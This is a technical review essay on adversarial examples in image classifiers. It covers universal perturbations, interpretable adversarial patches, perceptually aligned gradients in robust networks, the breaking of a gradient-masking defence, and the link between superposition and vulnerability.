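*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes that more robust attacks are easier for people to interpret, so it adds random shifts, noise and several networks to its attacks. Fort and Whitaker's pictures provide some support for this idea. They gained a little structure from those three additions but became coherent only with a suitable image prior. Universal perturbations are a useful test of the idea because an optimizer can make them robust in a different way, by averaging over photographs.

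Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, looked for the small pattern δ that minimizes

average over photographs x of L(x + δ, target class)

where L is the network's error, measured as if the target class were correct. They used photographs from ImageNet in ten broad classes such as "bird", "feline" and "truck". Magnified, an ordinary adversarial perturbation looks like noise, but the universal ones contained shapes resembling birds, cats' heads and the outlines of cars.

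To find out whether these shapes caused the effect, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation and tested each square alone. The squares that most often produced the target class also looked most like it. Larger values in those squares don't explain this, because the researchers rescaled the squares to equal strength. However, they judged the resemblance themselves, knowing which class to look for.

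They also shifted the perturbations across 256 photographs. After shifts of more than eight pixels, ordinary perturbations worked only at the 10 percent rate expected by chance. The universal ones became less effective but stayed above chance, even though the optimizer had never shifted or otherwise transformed the photographs.

Park and colleagues explain this result with a short argument. Let T be a shift. A shifted photograph T(x) is about as typical as the original, so a universal perturbation δ should work on it too, and the network should give the target class for

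T(x) + δ

Now shift this whole picture back. The result is

x + T⁻¹(δ)

which is the original photograph with a shifted perturbation. If shifts hardly affect the network's answers, it gives the target class here as well, so the shifted perturbation also works on x.

The argument applies to any transformation that keeps photographs typical and leaves the network's predictions mostly unchanged. It may not apply to a rotation of 20 degrees, since few photographs are tilted that far. Xu and Singh's ordinary universal perturbations failed completely under such rotations. Xu and Singh's stricter threshold also explains why they report that shifts of two pixels do serious damage, whereas Park and colleagues emphasize that some effect remains.

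A pattern can pass a shift test just because it works on many photographs and shifting an image has little effect on the network's output. In that case, the researcher learns little new about the pattern from the test.

### Stability without predictive value

Park and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment, in which a new network learns only from perturbed pictures with the wrong labels. The network classified 74.5 percent of unaltered test photographs correctly when trained on pictures with ordinary perturbations, but at most 23.2 percent when trained on pictures with universal ones.

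They also varied how many photographs had to share a perturbation. A perturbation for one photograph is an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and perturbations become closer to universal as more photographs share them.

| Photographs sharing each perturbation | Test accuracy of the new network | Percentage points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
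| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

As more photographs share a perturbation, it looks more like its target class, but the new network learns less from it. The network's accuracy has already fallen by more than half at 16 photographs, while clear shapes appear only at around 64. Keeping only the stable, recognizable patterns would therefore mean keeping those shared by 256 photographs and discarding those made for one, even though the discarded patterns raise accuracy about seven times as far above chance.

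One possible explanation is that two photographs have to divide the allowed change between them, so each gets a weaker perturbation. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the size of the perturbations made for single photographs. Accuracy didn't fall, and reached 76.6 percent. They suggest that a shared perturbation is a different kind of pattern because it has to interact with different fragile patterns in each photograph.

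Universal perturbations have some predictive value. With perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel value, new networks reached 26.5 percent accuracy after random relabelling. They still reached 19.1 percent after fixed relabelling, where learning from the visible content leads to wrong answers, so leaked robust features can't explain the whole effect.

The bird shapes may still be genuine cues for birds, despite the low accuracy. Universal perturbations for the same class look much alike, even from different starting points. A new network is therefore trained on nearly the same faint shape in thousands of pictures, and may learn that shape without learning much about how birds vary. Park and colleagues found that using more perturbations per class helped only slightly, but these would also have looked alike.

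A recognizable pattern also doesn't have to be robust in the worst-case sense. Park and colleagues gradually strengthened a universal perturbation, and an adversarially trained network never gave the target class. The ordinary network responded more often as the pattern got stronger, especially to the parts that looked most like a bird. So fragile patterns aren't always meaningless to people, and an ordinary network may respond to a faint bird's head that a robust network ignores.

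Universal perturbations also fooled separately trained networks less often than ordinary ones did. But an optimizer can average over networks too. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimized a single pattern against a collection of CLIP image encoders, focusing at each step on the encoders it fooled least. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 12/255, and it also fooled encoders outside the collection and larger models that caption pictures and answer questions about them. It worked better when the collection grew from 16 encoders to 64. In all these experiments, what a pattern survives depends heavily on what the optimizer averaged over.

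### Bees, traffic lights and flies

Since a surviving pattern does show something that affects the network, researchers have also used attacks to learn about networks. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues looked for attacks that people could describe in words. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted the internal activity of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and pasted its output into photographs as a patch covering a sixteenth of the area. The patch minimized

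average over photographs, transformations and positions of [ L(photograph with patch, target class) + roughness of the patch ]

where roughness is total variation. The transformations included rotation, changes of perspective, blur, noise and changes of colour.

The resulting patches affect the network much more than real objects do. When Casper and colleagues pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, the network's average confidence in that class was 0.0024. When they printed ten of their most effective patches and photographed them next to everyday objects, the average was 0.312. A patch that affects the network so much more than a real object may well contain content that people can't see. The researchers call this content "hidden motifs", and it could be causing the error even when the visible content seems to explain it.

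They therefore tested their interpretations with photographs that no optimizer had altered. One patch that made the network classify bees as flies contained colourful balls, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. The network classified a picture of a bee correctly with 55 percent confidence. After they pasted a photograph of a traffic light onto the picture, the network classified it as a fly with 97 percent confidence. Since nobody had optimized the traffic light to fool the network, its ordinary visible properties are a much more likely cause than an adversarial artifact.

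This was a proof of concept, and the published examples are favourable. For most of the attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches, and they show the six photographs out of 50 on which confidence in the target class rose most. Pasting other objects of the same size onto the bees would help rule out the possibility that covering part of a bee is enough to produce the effect.

Even so, the method found associations that feature visualization missed. Optimized images of the "fly" output showed little sign of traffic lights. A blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the optimized images of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. Casper and colleagues suggest that a visualization shows what is typical of a class, and similar classes share many typical features. A patch optimized on photographs of bees can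 show what makes the network mistake a bee for a fly.

### When is a surviving pattern a correct finding?

The answer depends on the claim. "This texture makes the network classify the turtle as a rifle" is true of the network that was tested, and useful to anyone who has to protect that network. "Coloured circles on a bee make the network classify it as a fly" is a broader claim, which a researcher can test with a photograph of a traffic light. "The network recognizes flies by coloured circles" is a claim about ordinary photographs of flies. To test it, a researcher would have to find such circles in those photographs, remove them and see whether the response falls.

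In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the test with natural photographs. For each pair of classes, they optimized ten patches and searched 265,457 natural images for those that caused activity near the end of the network most similar to that caused by the patches. They left out images for which the target class was among the network's ten most likely answers, pasted the 300 closest matches into photographs and kept the ten that worked best. They knew of nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, and the method reproduced all of them.

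The search's success depended strongly on how similar the two classes were. For 5,000 pairs that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9 percent of the natural patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with 10.4 percent of pieces cut from photographs of the target class and chosen with equal care. The search also found associations that are easy to describe. For example, a cat on an envelope makes the network output "carton".

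The team then tried to make the network classify clothing as vehicles and other traffic objects. The optimized patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. The same procedure produced all the optimized patches and required them to work at any position in the picture, yet natural images could rarely reproduce their effect when the classes were dissimilar. Many of these patches may therefore work through routes that natural images seldom activate, or the search may have missed suitable images. The researchers leave both explanations open.

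Planting an association in a network lets researchers check an interpretation against a known answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make twelve specific errors, such as answering "cicada" whenever a photograph contained a fork. They showed people images made by nine feature synthesis methods and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Each method had 100 participants, and random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

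Feature-level patches and the search for natural patches helped most, but participants did not find the triggers more than half the time on average with any single method. Feature visualizations built from waves showed no convincing sign of success. Patches made directly from pixels also did worse than feature-level patches, although the optimizer averaged over random transformations, photographs and positions for both. The most obvious difference is that the feature-level patches were made with an image generator.

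Casper and colleagues note that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real errors may be harder to find. They also chose triggers that most people would recognize, which favours methods that produce recognizable images. A method could do well on these triggers and still miss a pattern like the faint camera grid that affects the heron unit.

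## Why do adversarially trained networks give recognizable images?

Adversarial training changes the network itself, whereas the transformation test changes only the search for an image. After adversarial training, even a plain search, with no transformations or penalties, often produces recognizable images. This suggests that the static in ordinary visualizations comes largely from how the network was trained.

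### The first findings

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues noticed the effect in gradients in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The gradient of a network's error has one number for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. This picture looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers had done no processing beyond rescaling the numbers and clipping the extreme ones.

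They also attacked photographs with much larger changes than those used in training. The results looked like noisy versions of the originals when the network was ordinary, but often like members of another class when it was adversarially trained. Researchers call gradients *perceptually aligned* if they look to people like parts of the object the network is asked about, and often use the term for the resulting images too.

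Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activity in the last layer before the class scores, which they call the representation R(x) of an image x. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and looked for a change δ to the first that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

which is the distance between the two representations. In an ordinary network, the search ended with a picture that still looked like x₁ but had almost the same representation as x₂. In an adversarially trained network, the picture came to look like x₂, whichever photograph the search started from. This worked even for pictures of things that belonged to none of the training classes.

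When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change δ, the adversarially trained network's representation stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than any change used in training. Adversarial training had therefore affected how the network responded to changes well beyond the size it was trained on.

Maximizing a single value of the representation also produced recognizable images without a regularizer. The same property emerged from different starting images and appeared in the test photographs for which that value was highest. The researchers also visualized units of VGG16, an ordinary network, using random shifts and rotations. These transformations made the images clearer, but they were still much harder to recognize than those from the adversarially trained network.

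A search without a regularizer doesn't add the researcher's assumptions to the image, but adversarial training builds such assumptions into the network. The researcher chooses changes that people would ignore and trains the network to ignore them too. Engstrom and colleagues describe this as a prior on what the network learns.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate pictures. They started from random noise with the same average and covariance as photographs of the desired class, then adjusted it to raise the classifier's score for that class. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. With some of their horse and zebra classifiers, it changed the background instead of the animal, presumably because those classifiers had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

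The generated ImageNet pictures beat those from BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, on one standard measure of quality but did much worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another network classifies the images confidently, was 259, compared with BigGAN's 233. Their FID, which measures distance from real photographs, was 36.0, compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer to other networks. If so, part of a recognizable picture's effect on a network may come from something people can't see.

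*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims that robust networks have human-like vision rested mostly on looking at visualizations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel have since partly filled this gap with prediction experiments, in which an adversarially trained network's images helped people more than an ordinary network's did.

### Averaging over noise

If robustness causes the alignment, other ways of making a network robust should produce it too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with *randomized smoothing*, which replaces a network's output f(x) with

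average of f(x + u) over random noise u

The noise is independent for each pixel value and has standard deviation σ. Kaur and colleagues made each image by maximizing the average score of a class, using 20 samples of noise at each step. This procedure is the transformation test with noise as the only transformation.

The images resembled their target classes, although the network had never trained on adversarial examples. With more noise, the optimizer tended to produce a single coherent object, while with less noise it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Some images still lacked overall coherence, such as one of a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

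Averaging also gives a guarantee against chosen changes. If the averaged network gives its top class a probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than

(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can alter its answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.64. The noise itself typically has a total size of 194 in a 224-by-224 colour picture, about 300 times as much. Surviving a large amount of random noise therefore guarantees worst-case robustness only against tiny changes, and only for the averaged network.

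Kaur and colleagues combined averaging with training on noisy images, and the ordinary network they used for comparison had neither, so their result doesn't show that the transformation test is enough to make images recognizable. The training probably matters a great deal, because in the work on Direct Ascent Synthesis, averaging an ordinary network over noise and shifts gave little structure without a suitable image prior. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason: increasing the noise in the training loss has an effect similar to adding an objective that aligns the gradients.

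### Does alignment make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. To the usual error they added a penalty for each class t:

1 − cos(angle between the gradient of the score for t and a target direction g(x, t))

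The penalty is zero if the two directions agree. The simplest targets point from the training picture x towards a fixed picture of class t, or towards the average of all pictures in that class. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a picture to make it more typical of a class. Ganz and colleagues subtracted the change that would make it more typical of pictures in general, which leaves the part specific to the class.

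The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of total size 0.5 | Attack of up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total size 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
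| Adversarial, up to 8/255 per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training networks to have aligned gradients clearly made them more robust but considerably less accurate. Increasing the penalty's weight made the gradients look more like the target classes and made the networks even more robust.

It is less clear whether the benefit comes from resemblance to an object. A single arbitrary picture of each class gave most of the benefit, even though it can hardly show how every other picture should change. Perhaps any smooth target that varies little between pictures would keep the gradient from following fine-grained noise. Training towards smooth but meaningless pictures would be a useful control to test this.

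### Recognizable images with little robustness

Training for alignment can make a network robust, but a network can also have aligned gradients without being very robust. A defence proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* by Fort and Lakshminarayanan is the clearest example. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe how it works:

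1. Make several copies of the input at different resolutions, add random noise to each, and feed all the copies to the network together.
2. Train a separate classifier on the activity of each of several layers.
3. Combine the classifiers with a rule called CrossMax. After adjusting the scores so that no layer or class dominates, it uses a high but not the highest score for each class (the third highest in the released code), so that one fooled layer can't decide the answer.

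With the defence in place, optimizing a blank image for "cat" produced cat-like features. The defence also did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, without any adversarial training. Both results suggested that the defence was robust.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and built stronger attacks. They found that the network's randomness and the CrossMax rule made its error change erratically from point to point, so the gradient was a poor guide to nearby adversarial examples, a problem known as *gradient masking*. To get around it, they replaced CrossMax with a simple average while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the complete defence. They also averaged the gradient over the network's random choices, as attackers do to make printed objects that fool a camera.

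| Attack, up to 8/255 per value | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures come from 100 test pictures, with the evaluation repeated ten times to account for randomness. They replace figures from an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The corrected accuracy is higher than an ordinary network's, which is zero, but far below the AutoAttack estimate.

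The stronger attack found some recognizable changes, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, and others that were not recognizable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. They mention ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable changes but low robustness, as a similar case.

This doesn't contradict Ganz and colleagues, who changed the gradients directly and then measured robustness separately. In the multi-resolution defence, the recognizable images may come from the coarse copies and the noise, which favour broad shapes much as an image prior does. A clear image therefore doesn't rule out hidden ways of producing the same response in the network.

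### Sensitivity away from the data

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a more detailed explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so photographs occupy only a thin region of the space of all pictures. Srinivas and colleagues treat this region as a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving a photograph slightly along the surface gives another plausible photograph, with a different pose or colour, for example, while moving it off the surface adds something that photographs don't contain.

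Their central result says that a network has gradients along the surface exactly to the extent that it is insensitive to changes off the surface. The linear approximation shows why. Split the gradient g into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it:

g = g_on + g_off

If u is a small random change with variance σ² in every direction, the response changes by about g · u, and the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². If only the part of u that points off the surface remains, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

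‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

This ratio is the share of the network's sensitivity, and of its gradient, that points off the surface. If the surface has 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072 and a network is equally sensitive in every direction, then 99.3 percent of its squared gradient points off the surface, and an image of the gradient will look like static.

But why would robust training reduce mainly the off-surface part? Most methods penalize sensitivity in all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues use the example of a penalty on the size of the gradient:

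error + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

The training photographs all lie on the surface, so the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart, but it can reduce its off-surface sensitivity without increasing its error on them. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly g_off, while a very strong one should start to reduce g_on and make the network less accurate.

To test this, they estimated the surface with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They used several methods to train increasingly robust networks on CIFAR-10, and compared these networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model.

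- With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate robust training, off-surface sensitivity fell, accuracy stayed fairly high, and the gradients most resembled the diffusion model's.
- With too much robust training, sensitivity along the surface fell as well, accuracy dropped sharply, and the resemblance declined.

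The decline at high robustness is good evidence for this account, because a simpler theory in which more robustness always gives clearer gradients wouldn't predict it. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a diffusion model's gradients are only a stand-in for those of an ideal classifier, and that they haven't proved robust training must work this way.

They add that an ideal classifier would ignore parts of a photograph that carry no information about the label. In a task where birds and branches occur independently, its gradient would highlight the bird but not the branch. They tested a version of this idea by adding the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

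However, a network can still use "off the surface" patterns on natural inputs. An auto-encoder that compresses pictures heavily will drop faint details, such as the camera grid in the heron example, so this method could count the grid as off the surface even though it occurs in real photographs. The relabelling experiments suggest that real networks use many such faint patterns. Robust training probably removes responses both to these patterns and to ones that never occur in photographs, and a clearer gradient doesn't show how much of each it removed.

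### How many inputs does a network accept?

The off-surface account describes what happens close to photographs, but feature visualization often starts from noise, far away from any of them. Salvatore and colleagues studied this larger space in March 2026. For a class c, they define the network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

{ x : every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) > 0.9 }

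Here p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x. The set for "cat" contains every image the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, including static.

Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by running the usual optimization from uniform random noise and stopping once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate in two ways how many dimensions the resulting collection of images has.

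The *participation ratio* counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the collection's main directions. The ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

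The *two-nearest-neighbour* estimate uses the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, these distances are almost equal. In half of all cases, the second neighbour is at least 41 percent farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3.5 percent farther in 20. A reliable estimate would need exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, so the estimates for networks are lower bounds.

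The results for CIFAR-10, where a picture has 3,072 values, were:

| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject, and they propose that this causes adversarial examples. If the set of images a network accepts as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph will be close to it.

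A simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D shows the effect. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term

(D − d) / 6

With D = 3,072, this is about 470 when d = 250 but only 2 when d = 3,060. Another term depends on the ellipsoid's size.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks tended to have lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them to reduce the dimension. Lower-dimensional sets were also farther from noise. The squared distance from noise to the lowest-dimensional sets was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

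### Which samples looked like objects?

Robustness alone was not enough to make the samples recognizable. Salvatore and colleagues show samples from four networks:

| Accuracy under attack | Recognizable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.2% | none | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| 60.0% | dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.1% | horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

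Samples were recognizable only when they came from the classes with the fewest dimensions in the most robust networks. Even those networks differed greatly from people. The main directions in which the images they accepted varied matched those of natural pictures barely better than chance.

This seems hard to reconcile with the clear images obtained from adversarially trained networks in 2019. Part of the difference may lie in the search. Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as the network was confident, whereas a visualization usually keeps raising the response. Santurkar and colleagues also started from noise that already had the colours and broad layout of the class. The networks, image sizes and limits on the attacks used in training also differed.

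### What the dimension measures

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, which depends partly on where they started. It doesn't measure the dimension of the set of confident images, which is the full 3,072 for almost any network because a small enough change to an image in the set won't bring its probability below 0.9. A slight change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the samples stay close to their starting points. Their ratio is 3,060, almost the same as the ratio of about 3,063 that a million images of pure noise would have.

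This supports the claim that the network's sets lie close to almost any image. But it also means that the dimension and the distance from noise are not independent measurements. The farther the optimizer has to move an image, the more of its original randomness the image loses, and the ratio will tend to fall. Training networks to reduce the dimension, and then testing whether they become more robust, would give stronger evidence about whether a lower dimension causes robustness.

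Salvatore and colleagues ran a control with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. They collected images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave practically the same result, and the samples for both kinds of caption looked like noise.

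CLIP therefore accepts a huge variety of static even for a caption that describes nothing, so a high dimension doesn't mean that a concept is rich. The threshold also excludes most real photographs, whose similarity to a simple caption is typically only about 0.3. The samples show what can push CLIP's output far beyond its normal range, as an optimized image often does, but not how CLIP recognizes bedrooms.

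The findings of Srinivas and Salvatore are compatible if adversarial training removes the easy ways to raise a class score. In an ordinary network, static can raise the score quickly, so the optimizer stops before any shape appears. In a very robust network, static has little effect, so the optimizer has to make large changes in the directions to which the network still responds, many of which resemble parts of objects. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested the same networks across the full range from inputs near photographs to noise.

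### Whose features do the images show?

A clear image from an adversarially trained network may faithfully explain that network. But it doesn't necessarily explain an ordinary network, even one with the same design and training photographs, because adversarial training changes what a network relies on.

Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a simple task in which each picture has many weak cues, like those in the earlier example, and one strong cue that agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. With the same 10,000 weak cues as before, the best classifier adds up the evidence as follows:

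2.94 · (strong cue) + 0.06 · (sum of the weak cues)

where the strong cue is +1 or −1. On average, the weak cues contribute 18 in favour of the right answer and the strong cue about 2.6. But an attacker who can shift every weak cue by 0.06 reverses their contribution. Tsipras and colleagues show that any classifier with at least 99 percent accuracy on unaltered inputs gets at most 19 percent right under such an attack.

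They also prove that, when the weak cues are slightly stronger, adversarially training a linear classifier leads to 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack, the same as the strong cue alone would give. An image optimized for this classifier would show the strong cue. The same image would leave out nearly seven eighths of the evidence if it were used to explain the ordinary classifier.

The off-surface account works best when robust training removes only sensitivity that the classifier doesn't need. That isn't the case in this task, and real tasks probably involve both sensitivity that the classifier needs and sensitivity that it doesn't. The adversarially trained ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate pictures was only 45 percent accurate, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison reached 76.5 percent. The difference doesn't show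 which patterns the robust network lost, but two networks that give different answers on so many photographs can't be using the same evidence in the same way.

In the heron example, adversarial training would probably make the unit ignore the faint camera grid. The new unit's visualization would then accurately show a grey neck without a grid, but the original unit would still respond to the grid in every photograph from that camera. Retraining can also rearrange the network's features, and perhaps reduce their superposition, so the new network may not have a corresponding unit.

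The network behind the Inception Score, an ordinary network, confidently classified the pictures made by Santurkar and colleagues. This is some evidence that ordinary networks respond to something in these pictures. Removing the parts visible in the pictures from photographs would test whether ordinary networks rely on those parts to classify photographs.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give a robust network a more limited role, using its internal activity to measure how far apart two pictures are. They explain an ordinary classifier's answer by looking for a similar picture that it classifies differently, with an image generator supplying the candidates. The search starts with a path from the original picture to a real example of the other class, then gradually moves the end of the path closer to the original while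 the classifier keeps giving the new answer.

Zaher and colleagues use the robust network as an image prior and state that they are not trying to interpret it. The ordinary classifier still determines which pictures count as a change of class, so the method avoids presenting one network's features as another's. But because the method is designed to find changes that people can understand, it could easily miss the camera grid even if the classifier depended on it.

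## What inside the network produces the artifacts?

Adversarial training makes optimized images clearer, but that doesn't explain how static can excite a unit. One explanation is that networks store features in overlapping directions. The small activations that static causes in many unrelated features could then add up to a strong response in the wrong unit.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with 20 neurons produces 20 numbers for each input, so its activity is a point in a 20-dimensional space. If every feature has its own direction at right angles to all the others, the layer can store only 20 features. *Superposition* means storing more features than this by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this in ordinary training.

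Their toy model compresses a list of values x and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here a "feature" is one of the values in x, each of which stands for a property such as a floppy ear. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of learned constants. With five features and two dimensions, the model keeps only the two most important features if all five are usually present, but it can keep all five if they are *sparse*, meaning zero for most inputs.

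Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart. If each has length 1, a direction overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. When one feature has the value 1, its neighbours seem to have the value 0.31 even if they are absent. This false signal is called *interference*. The model removes the negative values by setting them to zero, and it can remove the positive ones by subtracting 0.31 from every result, but this also reduces a true value of 1 to 0.69.

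### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that the direction of a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, which is about the typical overlap between random directions in 100 dimensions. Without any threshold, the response to the target is

r = x₀ + 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)

| Change to the feature values | Effect without overlaps | Effect with overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Each value changes by e in the most harmful direction | e | 11e |
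| The changes have a total Euclidean size of e, divided in the most harmful way | e | 1.4e |
| Each value changes by e with a random sign | e | typically 1.4e |

In the first row, the 100 other features contribute 0.1e each, for a total of 10e, ten times as much as the target. In the second row, the attacker must divide a fixed budget among all the features, and the gain is only √(1 + 100 · 0.1²), or √2. More generally, if n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the gain under a Euclidean limit is √(n/m). The example has the equivalent of two features per dimension, and five per dimension would give a gain of about 2.2. Neither limit applies directly to an image classifier, because an attacker changes pixels, each of which affects many features.

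A threshold hides most of this interference on natural inputs. Suppose the network subtracts 0.3 and sets negative results to zero:

r = max(0, x₀ + 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀) − 0.3)

If each of the other features is independently present, with a value of 1, in one input out of a hundred, then more than three of them occur together in only about 2 percent of inputs, and the threshold removes all the interference in the rest. But an attacker who starts from zero and raises all 101 values by 0.05 gets a response of 0.25, while raising only the target by 0.05 would have no effect.

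Later layers can make the problem worse, because the false signals from one layer become inputs to the next. If each of ten layers multiplied the effect by √2 and all the errors lined up, the effect would grow by a factor of 32. The thresholds in each layer will usually keep the growth well below that.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with changes one tenth the size of an average input. The models became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, in close step with the number of features per dimension. Unlimited training data might not help, because overlapping directions remain the best way to store many sparse features. Interference from this overlap differs in this way from overfitting, which caused the adversarial examples in Nakkiran's task with black and white pictures. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant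 to say how much interference matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They first varied superposition by training 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. As features became rarer, the models stored more of them, and attacks did more damage. Vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. This fits the explanation, because opposite features interfere only negatively, and the model sets negative values to zero.

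They then varied robustness by training models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model. Attacks on that model activated many overlapping features at once, while natural inputs activated only a few.

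The first experiment changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should make models with rarer features look less vulnerable, so it can't explain the trend. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because adversarial training might discard features for some other reason and reduce the overlap only as a side effect.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found evidence for such a side effect. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Elimadi meant the weak features to represent the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those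 levels.

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result. The attacks had a size of roughly 1, a tenth that of an average input, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or invent any weak feature, so storing it was of little use. Still, the experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing fragile features, even if their overlap isn't what made them fragile.

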